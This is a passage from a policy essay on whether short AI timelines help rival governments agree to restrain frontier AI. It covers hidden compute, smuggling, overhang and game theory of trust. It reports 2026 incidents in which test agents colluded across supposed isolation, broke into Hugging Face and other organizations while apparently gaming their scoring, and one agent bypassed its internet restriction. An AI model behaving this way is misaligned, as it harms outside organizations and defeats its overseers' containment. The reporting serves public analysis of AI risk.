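It is also much less reassuring under restraint, because a cap stops the frontier from moving. Suppose a hidden project has 1 percent of the compute that the cap allows for a frontier run and benefits fully from progress in methods. It will match the capped models once methods have become 100 times more efficient, and then move ahead of everyone who kept the agreement. Catching up takes a little over four years at the threefold annual rate, two and a half years at the sixfold rate, and twenty months at the sixteenfold rate.

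An agreement that limits only the size of training runs would therefore get weaker every year. Its parties would have to lower the cap as methods improved, slow that improvement, or find the hidden chips.

### Other ways that concentration erodes

Some developers publish their models' weights, the internal numbers that training produces. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the result of the training run without paying for it, and needs compute only to run the model or train it further. A government can't recall the copies. In *How far behind are open models?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated that the best open models lagged the best closed ones by about a year. In October 2025, using a broader index of capabilities, it estimated an average lag of about three months. The two measures differ, so the lag may not have shrunk by that much. Even a one-year lag is short compared with how long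 a treaty would have to last.

Open weights may also become more dangerous after their release. A commenter on *AI 2040* objects that the scenario assumes nobody will use newly published techniques to bring existing open-weight models up to a dangerous level. If someone does, part of the compute for a future dangerous system has already been used, and anyone can download the result for free. An agreement that covers new training runs but lets its parties keep publishing weights would not prevent this.

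Developers can also split a training run between several sites. The chips in a run normally exchange updates constantly, which is slow between cities. However, each site can do many steps of training by itself before exchanging updates, though this makes training somewhat less efficient. Pilz and colleagues expect companies to turn to such methods because few places can supply gigawatts of power to one site. The largest developers thus have a commercial reason to perfect the technique that a hidden project would need most. Ten sites could share the 9-megawatt run in the table, each using less than one megawatt, and a data center that small attracts no attention.

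In 2022 China launched a National Unified Computing Power Network to pool computing capacity. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* compares it to an electrical grid. The network is a public program, and sharing capacity among many users is easier than training one large model across the country. But running it would give a government practice in managing scattered chips as one resource.

Smuggling matters more because it destroys the records of who ends up with the chips than because of how many chips it moves. American rules require exporters to trace their chips through the supply chain to the final users. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, finds that enforcement still has gaps and calls for stronger and more consistent checks on the intermediaries through whom buyers divert chips. Smuggled chips also stay useful for years. According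 to the Institute for Progress, developers have kept using previous generations of chips for frontier training for about four years.

China's chip industry still produces little compute. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* cites a report that Huawei would make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips in a year, which would provide less than 1 percent of the computing capacity that its American competitors produce. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, notes that executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly said that limited access to advanced chips is the main constraint on their ambitions. He also argues that the American advantage will last only if American and allied policy preserves it.

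Both sources favor export controls, but what helps the controls doesn't always help an agreement. Controls work if China has few chips, while an agreement to hold back works if each side knows where the other's chips are, even if there are many. An American official who wants to keep China behind should oppose a legal sale of a million chips, but the sale would at least leave a record that an inspector could use later. If China instead gets those chips through shell companies, or builds factories in secret because it expects to be cut off, the inspector has to start by guessing what China has. The controls may also shorten the time that compute stays concentrated, because they give Beijing a strong reason to develop a supply chain that no outsider can restrict.

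### Why AI arrives early

Two people may both expect dangerous AI in 2029 for different reasons. One may think that developers will get there by spending hundreds of billions of dollars on larger training runs, and the other that researchers, perhaps with help from AI, will find much better methods.

Suppose the first person is right and the decisive run takes 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is about four million H100-years, so finishing it in a year would take 4 percent of the compute that the AI Futures Project forecast the world would have at the end of 2027. Only a handful of companies could attempt this, and hiding it would be very hard. But if better methods achieve the same capability with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the run would take only 0.04 percent of that compute, and hundreds of companies, universities and governments might be able to afford it.

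Short timelines favor concentration if they result from scaling up compute, but undermine it if they result from better methods. Both have contributed similar amounts to recent progress, with compute somewhat ahead. Training compute has grown a little over fourfold a year, while better methods have cut the compute needed for a given result perhaps threefold a year.

That balance may not last. Growth in compute will slow if developers run out of power or money, and AI that automates AI research would speed up the search for better methods before it could build more chip factories. The fast takeoff that many forecasters now expect is mostly a takeoff in software. Its early stages would still favor whoever has the most compute, since a company needs chips to run millions of automated researchers and test their ideas. But the methods they discover could make large amounts of compute unnecessary.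 Spies or former employees can also pass methods to rivals far more easily than hardware.

This weakens the argument from short timelines. As the world gets closer to dangerous AI, the danger becomes more vivid and the motive to hold back gets stronger. But if software is driving the progress, the compute needed also falls fastest in those last months. A response in *Additional research for Plan A* similarly argues that hidden projects become much more worrying if an agreement starts deep into an intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves AI. According to the response, starting a year before AI can automate coding looks good, and starting earlier looks even better.

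### Compute overhang

Altman argued for short timelines partly because of compute overhang, the stock of spare chips that could make a takeoff sudden. People also cite overhang to argue against pauses, saying that chips would accumulate while AI development stopped.

In its simple form, the argument assumes that factories would keep making AI chips during a pause, even though nobody could use them for frontier AI. Pilz and colleagues describe a cycle in which better AI attracts users and investment, which pay for more chips, which make better AI. A long pause would break this cycle and presumably reduce chip orders, though companies would still buy chips to run the models they already had. The same cycle is a problem for Altman's version, because racing to AGI while chips are scarce pays for the factories that make them plentiful.

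A stronger version concerns agreements that deliberately let compute grow. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China hold back better methods but keep adding chips in data centers that both can inspect. Davidson's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood. Total compute in the scenario grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year without this growth would take about two weeks if the agreement collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

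Those last figures are hard to believe. A commenter on the post argues that research doesn't depend on compute alone. If an experiment takes a week to run, a thousand times more chips won't make it finish sooner, and squeezing a year of progress into a day would mean getting around nearly every such delay at the first attempt. But the objection is weaker for 2033. Even if the explosion took two months instead of two weeks, rivals would have much less time to react than the year they would have had without the extra chips. Davidson also notes that the overhang would give more companies and countries enough compute to start an explosion themselves.

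The alternative is to limit chips and let methods improve slowly. Davidson leans towards starting this way, though he isn't sure it's safer. Large models that reason in readable text are easier to supervise than small ones that reason in a form people can't read, and better methods are likely to leak to hidden projects. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one participant guesses that heavy restrictions on the supply of compute would gain 15 to 30 years. Another wants governments to destroy the chip factories and the machines that equip them, and expects rebuilding the supply chain and training cutting-edge models again to take 10 to 20 years, even if everyone then raced.

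The main weakness of this second proposal, identified in a reply to it, is that a hidden project with 100,000 chips might be decisive in a world that had given up its chips, though it would matter little in a world with hundreds of millions. With 100,000 H100s, the project could repeat the run in the earlier example in about five months. Negotiators would face a tradeoff, because allowing more legal compute would make hidden chips less important but a collapse of the agreement more dangerous. The proposer answers that most of the hidden chips would break after about five years and would be hard to replace once the factories were gone. If true, that would help a great deal, but owners could make their supply last longer by running the chips gently or keeping spares in storage.

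### How long rivals could keep track

The AI Futures Project has published the most detailed estimate of how much compute a party to an agreement could hide. Its supplement on covert projects, quoted in the thread under *Additional research for Plan A*, considers a competent Chinese effort that starts diverting chips a year before the agreement. It estimates that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (80 percent interval) by the start of the agreement without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently. Astral Codex Ten gives a corresponding estimate that the two governments could trace about 98.5 percent of existing chips through customer records and the size of the largest sites.

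One percent may be a great deal of compute, because the stock is growing so quickly. Participants in the thread give the median estimate as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that somebody finds the chips. That would be more than seven times the size of Colossus in March 2025, and probably more than all of China's AI supercomputers had then, even after scaling up the figure from Pilz and colleagues for the machines they missed. If the owners could use all the chips together, they could complete the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in ten days.

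If rivals reached an agreement earlier, they would have less compute to hide. One percent of the world's compute was about 100,000 H100-equivalents in early 2025, and the AI Futures Project forecasts that it will be a million by the end of 2027. A similar percentage hidden in 2030 would be even more compute.

According to Alexander's summary, the project calculates that a hidden stock of this size would need "somewhere north of a decade" to produce an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. Alexander helped with some of the writing but says the project hasn't officially endorsed his account. The estimate leaves just about enough time for the plan, which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

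A decade is much longer than the four years it took a project with 1 percent of the compute to catch up in the simple calculation above. This is partly because a decisive advantage takes more than catching up. The estimate also depends on what the agreement does. Plan A slows the improvement of methods, which delays the hidden project along with everyone else. It also lets legal compute grow a hundredfold in three years, so a hidden stock that began at 1 percent and never grew would fall to 0.01 percent. Neither would happen under a plain cap on training runs.

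Slowing the improvement of methods is the less certain of the two. One skeptic in the *AI 2040* discussion imagines a regulator with 200 staff trying to work out whether a foreign company's paper has left out the important details, and doubts that governments could slow progress by more than a factor of two. Halving the speed would raise the simple calculation's estimate from four years to about eight. The skeptic has more confidence in controls on chips and factories because chips and factories are physical objects. A commenter in the thread under *Additional research for Plan A* asks what would stop a hidden project from rediscovering methods that everyone else had agreed not to use.

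The project's members report that they had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain. Their estimate is untested, since no government has yet tried to trace every AI chip in the world. Even perfect tracing would not work forever. Alexander expects that chips and methods will eventually improve so much that a university's computers could train a dangerous AI, and he thinks an agreement between rivals who don't trust each other would then be impossible. He puts this a few decades away, but it would come much sooner if the compute needed fell sixfold or sixteenfold each year.

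If the decade is roughly right, the decade starts when the rivals begin to trace and limit chips. Governments that begin in 2035 instead of 2027 would have to trace the chips made in those eight extra years as well, and by then a given capability would require far fewer chips.

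## Does a vivid shared danger bring rivals to act?

Governments rarely make sacrifices as large as restraint requires unless something pushes them to. People who think short AI timelines make restraint easier expect the danger itself to push them. They think that if dangerous AI is close, leaders of rival countries will see the same alarming events at the same time.

### How an alarm is supposed to work

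An alarming event can change what leaders believe, because a president can dismiss a forecast of AI catastrophe more easily than an AI system that has just broken into a company. The event can also make acting politically safer. A leader who slows a profitable industry because of a forecast has to explain the lost money and jobs, but after an accident voters and legislators may demand action.

An accident also gives both rivals a shared time to start holding back. Suppose each would hold back if the other did, but neither wants to go first. No month stands out as the time to start, so they never do. If both then see the same accident, and each knows that the other saw it, each has a reason to expect the other to act now. Such expectations mattered a great deal in Fudenberg and Koh's models, so an accident that changed them could help even if nobody learned anything new about AI from it.

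The standard example is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba while messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow, and in August they and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The crisis revived test ban negotiations that had begun in 1958. The negotiators also finished quickly because they left out underground tests, after years of failing to agree on how many inspections a full ban would need. The United States and the Soviet Union went on testing underground, and their arsenals kept growing for years.

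Kennedy and Khrushchev also had a fairly clear idea of what they had to avoid. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested how much this matters. Players could each contribute money towards a group target, and everyone lost money if the group fell short. When players knew the target, they usually cooperated well enough to reach it, even if they weren't sure how large the loss would be. When they knew only a range for the target, cooperation collapsed. These were volunteers playing for modest sums, but the result is discouraging for AI. Nobody knows at what level of capability AI becomes uncontrollable, so even rivals who all fear that point may each decide they can safely go a little further.

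### What the companies did in 2026

The closest thing to a test with AI came in July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organizations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

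The companies responded by pausing some of their training. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September an OpenAI agent got around a restriction on internet access during training and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused all other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

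But each company decided for itself when to stop and when to resume. OpenAI began releasing its GPT-6 Astra model on September 3, six days after it restarted the large run, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22. The companies had stopped to repair their security, which is worth doing but is different from agreeing to hold back together.

Amodei asked for more in September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which took up the theme of an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Hosting an evaluator does little to hurt a company's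 position in the race, so it is not surprising that the companies matched each other on this first. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had delayed one of his own models but implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

The White House accord of September 29 also did not limit the pace of AI development. Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it, and it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

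In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It did so to improve its security and the model's alignment (how well the model's behavior matches what people intend). After training any model that advances the frontier, it will also wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable. Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Smaller research projects continued during the delay. But dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees are following them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

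Anthropic's delay is the clearest case in 2026 of a leading developer giving up time, but it is weak evidence about the effect of accidents. Amodei wrote that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay. His essay came just weeks after METR's report on Anthropic's faster progress, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press article on WPXI. METR's report may have influenced him more than the break-ins did.

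Rivals also have no way to check the delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the skeptical newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the day pretraining begins. Anthropic had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors in its share prospectus of October 26. The newsletter accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But a competitor deciding whether to wait too would want to know how long the delay really was and whether it had ended.

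Amodei doesn't think voluntary measures are enough. He wants a federal law with mandatory testing, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. It would require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. An American law would still leave Chinese companies free to continue. A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

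### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the US-China agenda before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and to open a communication channel for incidents. Mint reported that China's Foreign Ministry confirmed both.

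It was less clear how the channel would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough for it, or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said in a speech on November 10 that he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

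Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said in a television interview that they agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The governments did not include the agreement in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave a more general account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and ensure that AI remains under human control (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans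 in charge of military AI*, 2026).

By the end of November, the two governments had a dialogue, a planned alert channel and an unwritten understanding about weapons. They had not agreed to limit training runs, compute or the release of models. They had a version of the 1963 hotline but nothing like that year's test ban.

The alert channel could still prevent a disaster. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing would need to learn quickly that Washington had not ordered an attack. But the two countries can exchange alerts without slowing their AI race. Officials in 1963 also had five years of negotiations to return to, whereas the detailed plans for a cap on AI came mostly from outsiders, such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A.

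American officials have been fairly open about why they don't want to slow down. Before the September meeting, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence, his administration's term for AI, "exactly where it is", according to The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026). He also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, insisted that the dialogue with China must not drift towards global governance. This objection applies to more than a slowdown, since a cap with international inspectors would look to many people like global governance.

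Trump's tone changed somewhat in the autumn. After Shenzhen he told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), an Epoch Times report, says he also told Fox News that both of them wanted moderate safety regulations, but not if these would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". This is some evidence for the favorable argument, because Trump had resisted guardrails in September and publicly endorsed them two months later. But he also said that whoever wins the AI race "wins", which suggests that he was not about to accept a limit.

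Pressure from Congress may give him more political cover. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She wrote that this could not wait until 2027.

Beijing's position is less clear. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could produce AI that has goals in conflict with human expectations and threatens human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view. Chinese companies aren't acting as if they want to slow down either. Zhipu, for example, wants its next model to train itself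 fully. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies are beginning to expect AI that matches people, but not AI that far surpasses them.

The argument depends on rivals fearing the same danger, and they may not do so just because they see the same events. If Washington comes to fear losing control of superintelligence while Beijing mainly fears cyberattacks and unreliable products, both may want an alert channel, but only Washington will see much point in a cap.

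The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15, where Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026. Trade will probably take up much of it, since the leaders still have to settle a set of tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce that expires on January 10. Sky News Arabia reports that China's Commerce Ministry has accused Washington of double standards and called on it to end its unilateral restrictions. The complaint suggests that Beijing would also object to a proposal to slow AI, since a freeze would leave its companies behind and the American controls in place. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reports that Washington had pared down the G20's agenda by July. Washington has also asked the group not to govern AI. The two leaders might still agree on how to use the alert channel, but a broader limit looks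 unlikely.

The response may have been modest because the accidents of 2026 were too small. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, speaking about military AI, told VOA that fatal mistakes will recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He would rather have governments work out the dangerous scenarios beforehand. If leaders do need a catastrophe before they act, short timelines may make restraint harder. If dangerous AI arrives slowly, there is time for many accidents of increasing size, and governments can respond to one before the next. In a fast takeoff, the first accident large enough to persuade them may come with only months left, or may itself be the disaster they wanted to avoid. However, people may get used to a long series of small accidents.

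### How fear can speed up the race

Fear of AI can also make a government develop it faster. If officials think powerful AI would be dangerous in a rival's hands, each new sign of AI's power gives them another reason to stay ahead. Bessent argued this way in the same interview where he announced the understanding on military AI. He called Chinese models used in cyberattacks dangerous, and thought the best defense was for American developers to keep their technological lead.

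Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department released a rule tightening its chip controls. Washington already restricted the export of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but they could rent the same computing power from data centers in third countries. Suppliers now need a license if they know that a data center, anywhere in the world, will provide a Chinese company with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit also applies to linked data centers that share work.

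Twelve million units is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP training run described earlier would take more than fifty years on that many chips. But if better methods cut the compute needed sixfold each year, 750 chips could produce an equally capable model in about three months by late 2029. So the limit, though strict today, may become loose while a treaty is still in force.

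The rule was due to take effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met. The Commerce Department said it was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). So Bessent's department was tightening controls on China's compute while he negotiated the alert channel with Beijing.

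The department said it wanted to close a loophole in existing controls. The rule also came days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned amid allegations about a Chinese spy, so fear of AI does not fully explain it. Still, the rule shows that a government can seek a larger lead in the same week that it pursues talks about a shared danger. The rule may help future inspectors a little, because the department expects suppliers to keep records of how data centers check who their customers are. But it also gives Beijing another reason to make its own chips, and Bessent said China had already ordered few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy.

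The same reasoning appears among people who want to slow down. In his November essay Amodei called a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. In September he had argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and many seemed to think a larger lead would always be better. In that case, "get ahead first" can postpone restraint forever, because any lead can look too small to somebody afraid of losing it.

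Amodei's own company, Anthropic, builds frontier models partly to show the rest of the industry that responsible development is possible. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this also encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence, and that Anthropic's safety standards are still far too low to make up for it.

It is also uncertain whether the United States would lose its lead by slowing down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work closely. Chinese developers learn from the outputs of American models, copy methods that American companies have already tested, and sometimes obtain secrets or smuggled chips. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese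 companies would have older models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Restricting American developers' compute would shrink their lead, but probably not eliminate it.

These estimates are uncertain, and Chinese companies would have more reason to do their own research if they could no longer follow. The argument is also stronger for delayed releases than for a slowdown in research, since a company can still use an unreleased model to help build the next one. But if the estimates are roughly right, the United States could slow down by a few months without a treaty and see whether China responds.

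## Is there time to build trust?

If Washington slowed down for a few months to see whether China responds, it would be taking a small risk, and it could speed up again if China didn't. Rivals usually come to rely on one another by taking a series of such risks, each a little larger than the last. The main objection to the idea that short timelines make restraint easier is that they may not leave enough time for this process.

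Each side has to learn what the other means by its words, how it behaves after an accident, and whether it keeps a promise when it would benefit from breaking it. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that nuclear weapons evolved over decades, whereas AI may have changed before a negotiation ends. They think it may be too early for AI arms control and point instead to confidence-building measures, such as openness about military AI research, which reduce risk without imposing limits. But if rivals must take those measures first, they need even more time.

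A short race also weakens the usual reason for keeping promises. States have no government above them to enforce a deal, so they keep their word largely because they would suffer later for breaking it. If the race will soon be over, there is little time left for them to suffer those consequences.

### Small steps in place of years

Game theorists study this problem with a game that two players repeat. In each round, each side either holds back or races. A side gets C if both hold back, R if both race, and T if it cheats by racing while the other holds back. Suppose that each side holds back until it sees the other race, and from then on always races. A cheater then gains T − C once and loses C − R in every later round. If the chance that the game continues after each round is δ, holding back pays when

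δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

If T = 5, C = 3 and R = 1, the cheater gains 2 once and loses 2 in each later round, and the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. When δ is 0.5, play continues for one more round on average, so the gain and the loss cancel out.

Suppose the rivals expect the race to last about two years. If they review each other's conduct once a year, they can expect two rounds, so δ is about 0.5 and cooperation barely holds. If they review it every month, they can expect 24 rounds, and δ rises to about 0.96. Payoffs per round all shrink in the same proportion, so the threshold stays at 0.5. A cheater then gets one month's advantage and gives up the benefits of cooperation for the other 23.

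Frequent small steps can therefore replace years of interaction, as long as each side can see within the month what the other has done. If two delegations meet every month but need a year to discover a hidden training run, they are still playing the yearly game. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) gives a formula for how long this delay can be. With the payoffs above, it implies that cooperation holds if a rival notices cheating and responds within about 70 percent of the time the race is expected to last. That is nearly 17 months in a two-year race and about four months in a six-month one. The 17 months exceed a year because the race in Fearon's model can end while the cheating is still hidden, which cuts the cheater's gain short. If cheating is more tempting, with T at 21 instead of 5, the rival in a two-year race has two and a half months to notice and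 respond.

A known end date would undermine restraint more than a short race would. If both sides knew when the game would end, they would race in the last round because nobody could punish them afterwards. They would then have no reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the start. Fearon notes that this unraveling depends on fine details, such as both sides knowing the date. Forecasts of when dangerous AI will arrive vary so widely that no date is likely to have this effect.

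### When one violation ends the race

This repair fails if a single violation can give one side lasting superiority, because the formula relies on later rounds in which the victim can retaliate. Fearon sees the same problem in civil wars, where a faction that gains power under a peace deal may need to break the deal only once to cripple its opponents.

In an example with invented numbers and monthly reviews, 24 months of mutual restraint at 3 a month are worth 72. Cheating in the first month and racing for the other 23 is worth only 28. But suppose cheating might also produce a decisive lead before the rival can respond, and that such a lead is worth 720. A chance of about 6 percent is then enough to make cheating the better choice. A government with no wish to dominate anyone can do the same calculation from its rival's point of view, and may race for fear that the rival will cheat.

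Monthly reviews still help, because a month of cheating is less likely to be decisive than a year of it. They help a lot if a breakout requires a year of hidden work, but very little if automated research can turn a small lead into a decisive one within weeks. So frequent small steps can make up for a short timeline better than they can for a fast takeoff.

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) studied how the length of a race affects developers' behavior. In their model, pairs of developers compete over a number of steps. Each step brings a small benefit, and whoever finishes first takes a much larger prize. Unsafe developers spend nothing on precautions and move faster, but risk a disaster that wipes out their gains. Over time, developers copy whichever strategies do best.

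In the main example, the prize is 10,000, each step brings a benefit of 4, and unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast. If the race has 100 steps, the prize is worth 100 per step, far more than a developer can earn along the way. Unsafe developers then take over unless the risk of disaster is above about 78 percent. Yet once the risk is above 33 percent, everyone would be better off if all developers were safe, since going 1.5 times as fast doesn't make up for losing everything more than a third of the time. Between 33 and 78 percent, competition therefore leads developers to race even though this leaves them all worse off. With more than two teams, the upper end of this range is higher.

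If the race has a million steps, the prize adds only 0.01 per step, and safe developers usually prevail. Han and colleagues even found that safe developers could be too cautious when the risk was low.

The model also includes developers who start out safe and then copy whatever their rival did in the previous step. In a short race, including them doesn't change the thresholds, because an unsafe rival is already ahead by the time they respond. Detection doesn't help much either, because an unsafe developer that is caught loses only the benefit from that step, and to work in a short race, a penalty has to put the prize itself at risk.

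These results depend on how large the prize is relative to earnings during the race, not on how many years it lasts. AI companies already earn money from their models, so a two-year race could resemble the long one if its winner gained only a little more than the others. It would resemble the short one if leaders thought the winner would take nearly everything. The model contains no treaties, and developers who copy one another are only a rough stand-in for two governments. Han and colleagues also acknowledge leaving out the effect of talk about how close AGI is. Leaders who believe AGI is near may take the risks of a short race even if they are wrong.

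### How costly gestures build trust

In the repeated game, a state can cooperate with a rival it thinks would cheat at the first good opportunity. Trust in the ordinary sense is a belief that the rival doesn't want to cheat. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, explains how a state can create that belief with a costly signal, a gesture that an untrustworthy state would be unwilling to make. This works if trustworthy states will take greater risks to cooperate than untrustworthy ones. His example is Mikhail Gorbachev's announcement in December 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by half a million troops. A government that planned to attack Western Europe would have been unlikely to give up those troops.

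*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) describes a later version of the model. Each state is either benign or hostile, and knows only its own type. The payoffs are as follows.

| What happens | Payoff to a benign state | Payoff to a hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It exploits the other | 1 | 2 |
| Neither cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| The other exploits it | −1 | −1 |

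If the states meet just once, a benign state will cooperate only if it thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to be benign. Two benign states that each put that chance at one in three will end up in a conflict neither wants.

An earlier round with different stakes can prevent this. Its stakes must be high enough that a hostile state would rather cheat immediately than pretend to be benign, but low enough for a benign state to take the risk. If each side puts the chance that the other is benign at one in three, the payoffs in the table imply that the first round's stakes must be between two-thirds and twice those of the second. If each puts it at one in ten, the first round's stakes must be between 20 and 25 percent of the second's. A suitable first round always exists, but more distrust means that its stakes must be lower and fall within a narrower range.

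In theory, two rounds may be enough to build trust, and one well-chosen sacrifice could achieve more than years of polite meetings. That favors short timelines. But people were harder to convince in an experiment by Yoder and Haynes, in which 321 participants, almost all of them undergraduates, played the game for small sums of money. Cooperation in the second round was most common after a first round with intermediate stakes, as the model predicts. But even at those stakes, benign pairs ended up in conflict 60 to 80 percent of the time when initial trust was one in three. Governments have more information than students and more to lose, so the percentages may not apply to them. Still, one gesture persuaded people less than the theory predicts, and rivals who need several will need more time.

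By this standard, the companies' gestures in 2026 were weak signals. Hosting outside evaluators requires little sacrifice, and competitors couldn't verify Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks.

Suitable gestures will also become harder to find as dangerous AI approaches. A developer may be able to accept a six-week delay today, but the same delay could lose it the race once AI does most of the research. On a short timeline, gestures could quickly go from being too small a sacrifice to prove anything to being too dangerous to make, so rivals would do better to start early.

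### Does a deadline speed up bargaining?

A long future makes promises easier to enforce, but Fearon points out that it can also make agreements harder to reach. States will disagree about the terms of a deal, and the longer they expect it to last, the more each gains by holding out for better terms.

In his model, two states prefer different deals, and each waits for the other to give in. In one example, both discount future benefits by 10 percent a year. They take a year to agree on average, and have a 63 percent chance of agreeing within that time. At a discount of 50 percent a year, which is roughly what a two-year horizon implies, his formula gives an average wait of less than two and a half months. The wait is also shorter if going without a deal hurts more, so a vivid danger should shorten it too. These figures come from the version of the outcome with the longest delays.

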